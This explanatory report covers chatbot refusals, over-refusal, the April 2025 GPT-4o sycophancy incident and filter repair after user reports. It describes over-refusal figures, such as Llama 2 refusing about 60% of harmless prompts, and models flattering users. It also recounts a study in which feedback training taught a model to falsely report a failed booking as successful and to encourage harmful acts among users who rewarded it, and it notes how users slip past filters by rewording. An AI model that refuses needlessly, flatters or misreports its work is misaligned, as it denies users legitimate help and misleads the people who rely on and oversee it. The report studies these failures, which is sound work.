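Users can also get different answers by changing the reason they give for asking. In slides published by Better Internet for Kids (2026), a European Union platform for children's online safety, CCDH reported that people could easily get past safety filters by claiming that a request was "for a friend" or "for a presentation". An honest user in distress may therefore get a stricter answer than someone who knows to lie.

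Much less is known about whether chatbots respond differently depending on who the user appears to be. In the violence test, every researcher posed as a 13-year-old boy, so the results don't show whether the chatbots took age into account. None of the experiments described here compared identical requests from users who gave different education levels, races or religions, so they can't show whether chatbots unfairly refuse particular groups.

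### From an uneven refusal to an uneven harm

It is tempting to conclude that a chatbot that answers four times as many dangerous requests causes four times as much harm. For an answer to cause harm, four things have to happen:

1. The system answers the request.
2. The answer adds something that the user could not easily have got elsewhere.
3. The user acts on it.
4. Someone is hurt as a result.

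The chance of harm from a request is the chance that the system answers, multiplied by the chance of each later step given the ones before it. If one system answers four times as often as another, it causes four times as much harm only if the later steps are equally likely for both. Those chances may differ, because a permissive chatbot might give vague or wrong instructions, or its users might include more novelists and fewer people with violent plans.

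Li and colleagues measured only whether models answered, as did Mittal and, for the purposes of this comparison, Anthropic's misuse tests. OpenAI's factual tests also checked whether the answers were correct, but a correct answer may still be something anybody could look up. Dai and colleagues gave each model the text they wanted back, so a successful answer could not add anything to it.

The CCDH and CNN test came closer to measuring what an answer adds, because the researchers looked for information that would help an attacker. But they had no comparison group using an ordinary search engine. A Google spokesperson objected on this point, telling AFP that the test had used an older model and that, in Google's internal review, the current one provided nothing "actionable" beyond what a library or the open web offers.

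Google's argument works better for a single fact than for a plan. A library may hold a street map and a book about firearms, but the reader has to find them and put them together. Imran Ahmed, the chief executive of CCDH, said that a user can go from a vague impulse to a detailed plan within minutes. Saving that effort might matter a great deal to an impulsive teenager. An experiment could measure the effect by giving one group a chatbot and another only web search, then having experts compare the resulting plans. Until someone does this for the chatbots in question, neither Ahmed's claim nor Google's has much direct support.

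An experiment on the last two steps would be unethical, so the evidence has to come from real events. In February 2026, a shooter killed eight people at a home and a school in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. Eight months earlier, Malay Mail reports, OpenAI had banned an account linked to the killer because of usage connected to violence. The company did not tell the police because, it said, nothing had pointed to an imminent attack. The family of a badly injured girl is suing over that decision. The case doesn't establish that any chatbot answer helped the killer, or that another company's chatbot would have made a difference.

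There is good evidence that chatbots answer the same request differently, but only a plausible argument that the harm differs too. That argument is strongest when a chatbot gives someone a plan they could not easily have made alone, and very weak when it repeats what is in an encyclopedia.

### Whether refused users go elsewhere

*Displacement* occurs when a user refused by one chatbot takes the request to a laxer one. If most refused users did this, a strict company would protect its reputation but prevent little harm, and a shared baseline would be more valuable.

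The main reason to expect displacement is that it is easy. Li and colleagues found that a typical model complied with 21% of harmful prompts. If each model's decision were independent of the others', someone who tried five models would get an answer about 69% of the time. For violent crimes, where the compliance rate was at most 5%, the figure would be at most about 23%. The real numbers are probably lower, because models tend to refuse many of the same prompts. But a determined user would look for the more compliant models, and people can download and run the most compliant one in the test, Qwen3-32B, themselves.

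But a calculation about opportunities doesn't show what people do, and none of these researchers followed refused users to see where they went. Some may give up, most likely the impulsive users who worry Ahmed, since a delay could end a passing impulse. Others may not need to change companies, because rewording the question might work as well. GPT-4.1 refused 67% of Mittal's original requests but only 23% of the reworded ones. A shared baseline would do little about rewording unless it also required systems to recognise the same request in different words.

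Providers could supply the best evidence by checking whether users rephrase, stop or close their accounts after a refusal. But no single company could see what a user typed into a competitor's chatbot.

### What mistaken refusals cost

Models differ at least as much in how often they refuse harmless requests as in how often they comply with harmful ones. *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan, 2025) tested nine models on about 10,700 supposedly harmless prompts, along with a safety instruction. The larger of two Llama 2 models refused 62% of the prompts and the smaller refused 59%, while the other seven models refused between 2% and 8%. Llama 2 dates from 2023, so its results are mainly of historical interest, but they show how cautious a company can make a model. The safety instruction may have raised all the rates, and automated classifiers, not people,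 checked that the reworded prompts were harmless.

The prompts came in groups with the same meaning, such as a formal and an informal version of one question. For each refusal, Anonto and colleagues found the five most similar prompts that the model had accepted and scored how differently the model had processed them from the refused prompt. Mistral 7B refused 499 prompts and Qwen3 8B refused 500, but 41% of Mistral's refusals exceeded the researchers' threshold for a severe contradiction, compared with 0.4% of Qwen's. Two companies could therefore meet the same limit on over-refusal even if one treated its users much more arbitrarily.

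Mittal's strictest model, o4-mini, also seems to have refused many safe prompts. It refused 76% of a set of 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts. If all 450 produced usable results, it must have refused more than half of the safe ones, even if it refused every unsafe one. Azure's filter may again be responsible for some of these refusals.

The harm from a mistaken refusal, like the harm from a dangerous answer, depends on several things happening in turn. The person must be unable to get the information easily elsewhere, go without it, and be worse off as a result. The articles Dai and colleagues used are all free on Wikipedia, so a student who knows that loses a few seconds. Someone looking for information about medical abortion who doesn't know where else to turn could lose much more, particularly if the refusal suggests that the subject is forbidden.

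The wording of a refusal may itself do harm. Li and colleagues found that about 40% of refusals to requests about suicide and self-harm described the request or its purpose as wrong. Clinical guidance recommends a non-judgemental attitude, and the researchers worry that such replies could deepen a user's shame. They analysed only the models' replies, not users' feelings or later behaviour.

Reducing refusals also carries a risk. GPT-5 refused less than a third as many Wikipedia articles as GPT-4.1. OpenAI had introduced GPT-5 with an approach called "safe completions", in which the model tries to give a safe, useful answer where an older one might have refused. When CCDH sent GPT-5 prompts about self-harm, suicide, eating disorders and substance abuse, it classed 53% of the answers as containing harmful content, compared with 43% for an earlier GPT-4 model, according to the slides from Better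 Internet for Kids. The prompts and the older models differed between the two comparisons, so the fall in refusals may not have caused the rise in harmful answers. But a company that counted only refusals would have seen GPT-5 as an improvement and missed the rise in harmful answers.

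## User ratings as training data: the GPT-4o update of April 2025

Companies also collect users' ratings of a chatbot's answers and can use them to train its next version. In April 2025, OpenAI added a training signal based on such ratings to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The updated chatbot flattered people so heavily that OpenAI began withdrawing it three days after completing the release. Researchers call it *sycophancy* when a model agrees with, flatters or validates its user more than the facts or good judgement justify.

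### From a rating to a changed model

Paid raters often compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one, while ordinary users more often rate a single answer with a thumbs up or thumbs down.

Training involves far more answers than people could rate one by one, so the company first trains a *reward model*. This is a model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score, which should be higher for answers that people would prefer. When the ratings are comparisons, engineers usually train the reward model to make the following quantity, called the loss, as small as possible:

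loss = −log σ(r(x, preferred) − r(x, rejected))

- x is the prompt. "Preferred" is the answer the rater chose, and "rejected" is the other one.
- r is the reward model's score for an answer to that prompt.
- σ is the sigmoid function, σ(t) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−t)), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Here it gives the reward model's estimate of the chance that a rater would choose the preferred answer.
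- log is the natural logarithm. The logarithm of a number between 0 and 1 is negative, so the minus sign makes the loss positive.

If the preferred answer scores 2 points more than the rejected one, the estimated chance is 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. If the two answers tie, the chance is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If the rejected answer scores 2 points more, the chance is 0.12 and the loss is 2.13. Over many comparisons, the reward model therefore learns to give higher scores to the kinds of answers people choose. The formula has no term for truth, so the model will learn to reward whatever quality raters consistently favor, whether accuracy or flattery.

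A thumbs up comes without a rejected answer to compare, so engineers need a different method, such as training a model to predict how likely an answer is to get a thumbs up.

The last step is reinforcement learning. The chatbot's language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training changes the language model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses an idealised version of this step that penalises moving too far from the original model. In this version, training multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^(β × score), then rescales the results to add up to 1. The number β is larger when the company optimises harder for the score.

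Suppose a model flatters in 20% of its answers to a prompt and is honest in the rest. If flattering answers score one point higher and β is 2, flattery rises to about 65% after training. If the model had never flattered on that prompt, flattery would stay at zero, because this kind of training amplifies what the model already does.

### How a change of weight reverses the ranking

A company usually combines more than one score. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists several considerations in setting its reward signals, including whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow the Model Spec, and whether users like them. The relative weights of these signals shape the finished model.

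In a hypothetical example, a user asks for an opinion on a weak business plan, and the model can give an honest answer or a flattering one. Each answer's total reward is its main reward plus a weight times its predicted thumbs-up score.

| | Main reward | Predicted thumbs up | Total at weight 0.2 | Total at weight 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest answer | 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.04 | 1.10 |
| Flattering answer | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.94 | 1.15 |

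The honest answer leads by 0.2 on the main reward, and the flattering answer leads by 0.5 on predicted thumbs up. The totals are equal when the weight on thumbs up is 0.4 (0.2 / 0.5), and the flattering answer scores higher at any weight above that.

This can happen even if nobody at the company wants flattery. An engineer might raise the weight on user ratings because thumbs-down ratings often point to real mistakes. The main reward still ranks the honest answer higher, so someone who checked only that reward would find nothing wrong.

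### What the tests showed before the release

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. Each had looked beneficial by itself. One of them added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company also found that ChatGPT's memory of a user made sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that memory increased it broadly.

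OpenAI did not publish the weights it used, so outsiders can't tell how closely the real case resembled the invented one. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation. They report that OpenAI's teams examined the update and found that they had given too much weight to exchanges users liked.

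The company had several chances to notice the problem before release.

| Check | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline tests | Prepared questions on mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Trial with a small number of users | Thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage | Users seemed to like the new model |
| Expert testers | Long hands-on conversations | Some said the model felt slightly off |

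None of these checks measured sycophancy directly. OpenAI also ran safety tests, but they dealt mostly with malicious users seeking harmful material, plus some high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health. The Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy, but OpenAI had no release test for it. Its competitor Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries.

The user trial was also a poor check on this change because OpenAI had used thumbs-up ratings as part of both the model's training and its evaluation. If flattery raised the training score, it would probably raise the trial score too.

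OpenAI staff called the new version HH. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that people in the trial preferred its answers and were more likely to come back daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH was too eager to keep conversations going and praised users extravagantly. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back an update with good figures because a few experts disliked it, and it chose to release the update. It later called that decision "the wrong call".

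### How OpenAI withdrew the update

OpenAI began releasing the update on 24 April and finished the next day. Users soon complained that ChatGPT was calling them geniuses. One jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential.

By Sunday, OpenAI could see something was wrong. It changed the system prompt late that night, which quickly reduced much of the problem, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours. User feedback helped both cause and expose the failure. The complaints were more useful than the thumbs ratings because people said what they disliked.

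Returning to an earlier version did not fully solve the problem. OpenAI restored a model from late March, which was one of the last couple of updates that its chief executive, Sam Altman, said had made ChatGPT too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI didn't want to go back further and lose improvements in mathematics, science and coding. When a company bundles many changes into one model, it can't easily remove only the bad one.

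OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, attributed the model's sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. The company promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, let more users test models before release, and offer a choice of personalities. The developer Simon Willison had called that post "relatively thin", but he welcomed the longer account of 2 May and compared it to a good report on a service outage (Willison, 2025).

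In the longer account, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and consider an optional early trial for interested users. It also promised to announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations. Its most important commitment was to treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a release, even when the only evidence was expert judgement and the user figures looked good. That would have addressed its mistake in April. But OpenAI named no outside body to check whether it kept this promise, and staff will still have to choose whenever testers' judgement conflicts with the user figures.

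### Earlier warnings about training on feedback

Researchers had known about the general problem for years. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) describes earlier work in which researchers found sycophancy in several commercial assistants, then looked for a cause in existing preference data and found that raters tended to prefer responses that matched the user's views.

Five months before the GPT-4o update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested what might happen if a company trained a chatbot directly on users' ratings (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, 2024). They used a small Llama 3 model that had already had safety training. Other language models played the users and gave positive or negative feedback, and the researchers repeatedly retrained the chatbot on that feedback.

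In one setting, the chatbot tried to book a ticket, but its tool returned an error. Simulated users disliked hearing about errors and could not see the tool, so the chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. In a therapy setting, it learned to encourage drug use, theft or violence when users wanted approval. It still learned to do this when only 2% of users would reward such encouragement. It recognised those users from descriptions of their character and gave everyone else appropriate advice.

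The obvious remedies worked poorly. Adding safety examples barely helped in the therapy setting, even when they made up as much as three quarters of the training data. When another model filtered out harmful conversations before training, the booking assistant stopped falsely reporting success but began to talk users out of travelling. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed little change, and none in the 2% experiment. A company's model could therefore pass a shared sycophancy test and still flatter a small group of users dangerously.

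The researchers deliberately simulated users who rewarded bad behaviour, and no real people took part. They admit that one of their four settings was unrealistic. The results show what training on such feedback can produce, but the experiments couldn't measure how often real users give it.

Shapira and colleagues measured the tendency in publicly available reward models. They took factual questions and added a wrong suggestion from the user, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure", or had the user challenge the model's first answer. For each prompt they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user's error and 64 that corrected it. The agreeing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts.

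They then had a model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more answers made the results more sycophantic on prompts where the reward model scored agreement higher than correction, and less sycophantic on prompts where it scored correction higher. The second group was the majority, so preference training often moves a model towards the truth, but it does the opposite on a large minority of questions.

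Shapira and colleagues also suspect that the problem is worse when people rate answers to their own prompts. Someone who believes a false claim may mark down a correction that an independent rater would have preferred. The researchers did not test this idea, but ChatGPT's thumbs ratings come from the people who wrote the prompts.

To correct this, they propose subtracting a penalty whenever the model agrees with a user's false belief. In the invented example above, with a weight of 0.5, a penalty of more than 0.05 on the flattering answer would make the honest one score higher again. But the company would need a reliable way to detect unwarranted agreement, and a model may learn to agree in ways the detector misses.

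### The 2026 study of flattering advice

Factual errors are the easy case, because researchers can look up the answer. People also ask chatbots whether they were right to lie to a partner or ignore a friend. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, published in *Science*, studied sycophancy in this kind of advice. They tested 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Qwen, DeepSeek and Mistral on three sets of prompts:

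- On 3,027 general requests for advice, the models endorsed the user's action 48% more often than people did. The human rate was 39%.
- On 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where users had voted that the writer was in the wrong, the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases.
- On 6,560 statements about harmful actions, such as forging a supervisor's signature, the models endorsed the action in 47% of cases.

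The percentages count only responses that clearly approved or disapproved, as classified by a language model whose reliability the researchers had first checked. The human figure for Reddit is 0% because the researchers chose only posts where the community had ruled against the writer. That zero makes the result sound especially damning, but an individual reader would sometimes have disagreed with the community's verdict.

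In one of these exchanges, described by The Decoder, someone asked whether it was acceptable to hang rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The top-voted human reply explained that visitors were supposed to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o's reply called the person's intention to clean up "commendable" and the lack of bins unfortunate.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 American participants. In two of them, people imagined themselves in a dispute and read one reply that either approved or disapproved of their behaviour. In the third, people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. They then rated how right they felt and how willing they were to repair the relationship, on scales from 1 to 7.

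| Experiment | Participants | Feeling "in the right" after flattery | Willingness to repair after flattery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, friendly or machine-like tone | 804 | 62% higher | 28% lower |
| Imagined dispute, reply labelled human or AI | 801 | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Real dispute, live chat | 800 | 25% higher | 10% lower |

The effects were smallest in the most realistic experiment, where willingness to repair fell by about half a point, which is still a lot for one short conversation. When participants wrote to the other person, 75% of those who had received disapproving replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received flattering ones.

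A friendly tone made no significant difference to these judgements. Neither did telling people that the reply came from an AI, although they trusted those replies less. A cooler tone or a warning label would therefore probably do little to reduce the effect of flattery.

Cheng and colleagues compared approval with disapproval and had no neutral condition, because readers often took neutral replies as approval. Some of the difference in the table may therefore come from critical replies making people more apologetic than they would otherwise have been. The experiments also measured what people intended to do, not whether they later made peace with anyone.

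Choosing the right human comparison is also difficult. In a reply to a critical letter in *Science*, published under the title *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, Cheng and colleagues accepted that any single human baseline is imperfect, because people use the same chatbot as an adviser, an editor and an assistant. They had compared the models with strangers who had no stake in the dispute. The results held when the models were compared with paid online workers, but nobody knows whether a close friend's answers would be more or less flattering than a stranger's.

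The ratings are the most troubling result for anyone who trains models on user feedback. Participants rated flattering answers 9% to 15% higher in quality, trusted the flattering chatbot more, and were 13% more likely to say they would return to it. Many called it "objective" or "fair". Stanford (2026) suggests that people failed to notice the flattery because the models seldom said outright that the user was right. When someone asked about having spent two years pretending to a girlfriend that they were unemployed, a model praised their apparent "genuine desire to understand the true dynamics" of the relationship.

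### What ratings can and cannot correct

OpenAI defends ratings on the grounds that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. This is fair when the user can recognise the failure. A programmer knows when code crashes, and a cook knows when a recipe has left out the flour. Ratings can also reveal over-refusal, since the student who asked how not to "bomb" a test knows the question was about revision. A company that ignored ratings would lose an easy source of information about mistakes its own tests had missed.

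But a thumbs-down on a refusal doesn't show whether the refusal was wrong. The student may give one, and so may someone who wanted to build a real bomb. Someone has to compare the request with the provider's rules before using the rating, as companies can do when they investigate reports of individual bad outputs. If a company instead trained on all the ratings without this check, it could weaken the guardrails it wanted to keep, unless its safety signals were strong enough to compensate.

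A thumbs-up is even harder to interpret, because a satisfied user may be the one harmed. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for signs that the chatbot might distort users' beliefs, replace their moral judgement or take over personal decisions. Using software that summarises conversations without showing them to researchers, the team found severe potential for such harm in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. In a separate collection of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for harm received a thumbs-up more often than average.

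Most of these were signs of possible harm, and people who choose to rate a conversation may differ from those who don't. Some users might have sensible reasons for wanting the chatbot to decide. But Sharma and colleagues found a few people who had sent messages the chatbot wrote for them and later regretted it, with comments such as "it wasn't me". A rating given before the message was sent could not have recorded that regret. OpenAI's promise to weight long-term satisfaction is meant to address this delay, but asking people about an answer a month later is much harder than collecting a rating right away.

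Ratings also come only from the user. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, the flattering replies were less likely to consider the other person in the dispute, who never saw the reply and could not rate it. Private ratings also fail to protect someone whose face a user has put into a sexual image, because the user may be pleased with the result.

### The commercial reason to keep flattering

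A company that reduces flattery may lose customers. In August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in place of GPT-4o. GPT-5 was less validating, and experts told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that it was safer for people in mental distress. Some users complained that it was cold. By October, the head of ChatGPT was warning employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with users and that the company faced its greatest competitive pressure yet. A linked memo set a goal of raising daily users by 5% before the end of the year.

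Cheng and colleagues doubt that market forces alone will solve the problem and suggest that regulators require audits of chatbots' behaviour before release. This is a good argument for a shared baseline, because a cautious company would lose fewer customers if its competitors had to limit flattery too. A list of prohibited outputs would not be enough, since "your intention is commendable" is harmless in most conversations. The companies would need a shared test with a pass mark, and they would first have to agree on how often a good adviser should take the user's side.

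## From a user report to a repaired filter

Training on ratings changes many of a model's answers at once. A report about one bad output allows a more precise fix, because someone at the company can read the conversation, decide which rule the answer broke, and repair the filter that missed it. OpenAI has published a fairly detailed account of how it repairs a filter. It has also published several shorter accounts of what it does with reports, but they overlap little with the first.

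### OpenAI's repair cycle in 2022

*A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built an early version of the moderation endpoint that Dai and colleagues later tested. The classifier scored text for sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment, with separate scores for sexual content involving minors, hateful threats and very graphic violence.

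Violations are hard to find because most traffic is harmless. In a sample of users' prompts, 0.04% involved self-harm and 0.017% contained hateful threats, so someone who read 10,000 prompts would find about four of the first kind and one or two of the second. OpenAI therefore used the current classifier to help find material for the next one:

1. Engineers drew a large random batch of live traffic, masked personal information, and ran the current classifier over it.
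2. They picked some samples at random, some with high scores, and some with scores near 0.5, where the classifier was least certain.
3. Annotators labelled these samples against written instructions, and auditors checked part of their work.
4. Engineers retrained the classifier on the enlarged set.
5. Staff looked for new errors before release, and engineers added examples to correct them.

Engineers call this way of choosing samples *active learning*. To test it, Markov and colleagues trained one classifier on actively chosen samples and another on random ones, adding about 2,000 samples in each of three rounds. About 40% of the actively chosen samples contained something undesired, compared with 3.4% of the random ones. A batch of 2,000 actively chosen samples included roughly 37 examples of self-harm, while random selection would have found two.

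Overall agreement was almost useless for measuring label quality, because an annotator who marked everything harmless would have been right about 97% of the time on random samples. For each category, the auditors instead checked ten samples that annotators had labelled as violations and ten that the classifier had flagged as probable violations.

Retraining can also break things that used to work. Earlier versions confidently rated the phrase "black women." as hateful. In one set of training data, 17 of the 21 examples containing "all immigrants" were hateful, so a model could learn to react to the phrase itself. Engineers added 69,000 curated synthetic examples, some of which applied the same insult to groups of people and to objects such as a black blanket. Average precision for hateful content rose from 0.417 to 0.551, on a scale from 0 to 1 where higher scores mean finding violations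 with fewer false alarms. Some bias remained, and the word "gay" could still raise a text's hate score.

Acting on every complaint can introduce new errors. If engineers respond to reports of missed slurs by adding only hateful examples to the filter's training data, the filter may start blocking harmless mentions of the people those slurs target.

The cycle that Markov and colleagues describe does not include user reports. Its examples came from sampled traffic, public datasets and synthetic text. Engineers could well have learned what to look for from complaints, but that is a guess.

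### A classifier that reads the policy

The 2022 classifier inferred what to flag from labelled examples, without processing OpenAI's written policy, so changing what it flagged meant labelling more examples and retraining it. In October 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, two downloadable models that take a policy and a piece of text and judge whether the text breaks the policy. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), the models also write out their reasoning for developers to read.

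Some repairs then require only an edit to the policy. If the filter keeps blocking the student who asked how not to "bomb" a test, the developer can add a sentence about exam slang and try again. Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly* reports that such a change takes hours, not weeks. The developer still has to check that the new sentence doesn't cause the filter to miss content it should block.

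OpenAI first developed the method for its own use, in a tool named Safety Reasoner. When OpenAI launches a new model, it often starts with a strict policy and adjusts it as staff learn more about the actual risks. Starting strict makes sense for dangerous subjects, though the model probably refuses more harmless requests from the first users.

OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) gives these results:

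| Model | All policies judged correctly | F1, 2022 moderation data | F1, ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard, larger | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, smaller | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| Safety Reasoner | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
| GPT-5 in thinking mode | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |

F1 combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of violations caught. The 2022 data came from Markov and colleagues, and ToxicChat consists of questions people asked an open-source chatbot.

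The 46.3% accuracy comes from a strict test, in which OpenAI gave the model several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if it was right on every one. A model that judged each of seven policies correctly 90% of the time would get all seven right only 48% of the time, if its errors were independent. OpenAI did not state how many policies it used, so the figure can't be converted into an error rate for a single policy.

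OpenAI says that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform a model that reasons from the policy, and that reasoning takes more time and computing power. In some launches, safety reasoning used as much as 16% of the total computing power. For subjects such as biology and self-harm, OpenAI therefore runs small, fast classifiers first and passes only the relevant material to Safety Reasoner. The written reasoning may also contain invented content that doesn't reflect the policy, so a developer who uses it to diagnose a mistake could edit the wrong sentence.

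*Runtime Verification of Multiple Natural Language Criteria for Agent Governance* (2026) cites another such guardrail, SingGuard. Its developers say it adapts to a given policy and handles more than text, whereas the gpt-oss-safeguard models are text-only.

### What a reported conversation can set off

A ChatGPT user reports an answer by tapping thumbs down, then "Select an issue", then "Safety or Legal concern". Automated systems and a trained team review reports, according to OpenAI's *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals*. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* lists possible consequences, including warnings, limits on sharing, and restricting or closing an account.

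Most of these measures act on a user or on shared content. That is appropriate if the user has been asking for bomb instructions. But a user who reports an unprompted slur has done nothing wrong, and banning an account will not stop the model from producing the slur again.

The most serious cases can reach the police. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), published two months after the Tumbler Ridge shooting, explains that trained staff read flagged conversations in context and decide whether to dismiss them, ban the user or investigate further. OpenAI notifies the police of an imminent and credible risk to others, and a case can meet its criteria even if the user never mentions a target, a method or a date.

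OpenAI describes one route from a report to a filter. Its Model Quality team may review reported websites and other content, then apply filters to keep ChatGPT from relying on unreliable sources. This could deal with a fake news site, but repairing a self-harm classifier is a different task.

Anthropic documents a closer link between user reports and repairs. According to its *Is my data used for model training?*, the company may use conversations flagged for safety review to train models for its Safeguards team, including models that detect breaches of its usage policy. ConductAtlas quotes a May 2026 privacy policy under which Anthropic uses flagged conversations and material that users report, even after a user has opted out of training. These terms permit a repair but don't show that one followed any particular report.

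Specially trained teams at Google review feedback on the Gemini chatbot together with the conversation it concerns. Google's *Send feedback or report a problem with Gemini Apps* gives the purpose as identifying, addressing and reporting problems, but "addressing" could mean anything from a ban to a new filter.

Someone who sends a report also hands over the conversation around it. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* warns that the company may train on the entire conversation even if the user has opted out. The main terms for consumer accounts in late 2026 were as follows:

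| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chats | May train models unless the user opts out | May train models if the user allows it | A user setting controls use for improving Google AI |
| Chats attached to feedback | May train models, even after an opt-out | May train models; storage for up to 5 years | Review by trained teams |
| Deleted chats | Erasure within 30 days, with exceptions | Erasure within 30 days, with exceptions | No erasure of chats that human reviewers have seen, for up to 3 years |
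| Other safety terms | Storage of temporary chats for up to 30 days | Storage of flagged chats for up to 2 years and their safety scores for up to 7 | Possible human review for protection, even with the activity setting off |

OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* exempts from deletion chats that the company has already separated from an account and chats it must keep for security or legal reasons. Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* has similar exceptions for legal duties, disputes and enforcement. Deleting a chat that has already been used in training doesn't remove it from the finished model.

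The companies therefore document that staff may read a reported chat, that they may act against an account, and that the chat may become training data. It is reasonable to infer that a report about a missed slur leads someone to label the example, retrain the classifier and check the result, since OpenAI knows how to do all of this. But the person who sent the report has no way to confirm it.

Ranking Digital Rights' *Preliminary Standards for Generative AI* sets a better minimum, which is that users should be able to track a report and see whether action followed. OpenAI promises to tell people about enforcement action "as appropriate", but that promise doesn't cover repairs to the model. Outsiders can't easily check for repairs themselves. *AI Chatbots Need the Guardrails Social Media Never Got* (Belli, 2026) points out that only the user and the company can see a chatbot conversation,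 so an outside auditor may have to ask users to donate theirs.

### When people report some failures more than others

Suppose a chatbot produces 1,000 unprovoked insults in a month and gives 1,000 pieces of dangerous advice to people who want to lose weight quickly. Users report 10% of the insults but only 0.5% of the diet advice, because most of those who get the advice asked for it and are pleased to have it. The company then retrains its filter on the reported examples. Assume this removes 80% of the insults but only 5% of the diet advice.

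| | Insults | Diet advice | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad outputs before the repair | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Reports, used as the repair set | 100 | 5 | 105 |
| Bad outputs after the repair | 200 | 950 | 1,150 |
| Reports after the repair | 20 | about 5 | about 25 |

Bad outputs have fallen by only 43%, and more than four fifths of those that remain are in the category hardly anyone reports. But reports have fallen by about 76%, so the manager responsible will probably think the repair went very well.

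If the company knew the reporting rates, it could balance the totals by giving each diet report 20 times the weight of an insult report. But the filter would still be learning from five conversations, which can't cover the many ways people ask about dieting. The company usually won't know the rates either, because it would first have to find the failures nobody reported. Small counts also vary a lot by chance. If reports average five a month, two in one month and eight in the next would be unremarkable, though the change would look alarming on a chart.

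Sampling live traffic avoids this bias, which is a strong argument for the cycle OpenAI described in 2022. But choosing samples by classifier score introduces another bias, because the classifier mainly finds failures it can already partly recognise. Random sampling can find the rest, but slowly. If a million answers contained the 2,000 failures above, reading 10,000 at random would find about ten of each kind. User reports are still useful for finding failures nobody thought to look for, as long as the company doesn't treat the number of reports as a measure of harm.

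### Whether one company's correction reaches the others

A correction spreads most easily when several products use the same hosted filter. If OpenAI retrains the classifier behind its moderation endpoint, every application that calls the endpoint gets the new version. A downloaded copy of gpt-oss-safeguard does not change, and each developer chooses its own policy. OpenAI, Google, Discord and Roblox have formed a non-profit called ROOST to build shared safety tools. ROOST's plans include policy templates and evaluation datasets, according to Maginative. Developers could share a correction by improving the wording of a rule in a template.

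Training examples are harder to reuse. The classifier built by Markov and colleagues beat Perspective, a rival tool from Google's Jigsaw unit, on data labelled with OpenAI's categories, but Perspective did better on most of the categories in Jigsaw's own data. A company might have to relabel another's repair set before using it.

Companies already have a working system for detecting known images of child sexual abuse. Organisations such as the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children and Britain's Internet Watch Foundation keep lists of *hashes*, short codes computed from confirmed images. A company computes the hash of each uploaded picture and looks for a match. Hash-matching is one of OpenAI's detection methods. Companies can share the codes without passing on the images, which would often be a crime.

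An ordinary cryptographic hash changes completely when one pixel changes, so image systems use hashes that tolerate small alterations. A simple version shrinks a picture to an 8 by 8 grid and records whether each square is brighter than average, which gives 64 ones and zeros. Resizing the picture might change two of them, and a system that allowed five differences would still recognise it. A newly generated picture, with another pose and background, could easily differ in 30. The list has no entry for the new picture, and the hash records patterns of light and dark, not what the picture shows.

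Once a reviewer confirms that a generated image is abusive, its hash can be added to the list. That helps other companies block copies, but the generator can still make a different abusive image. Stopping an image that isn't on the list yet depends on the model's training or on a classifier that recognises the content. Hashes are even less useful for chatbot answers, since a model can word the same dangerous advice in many ways.

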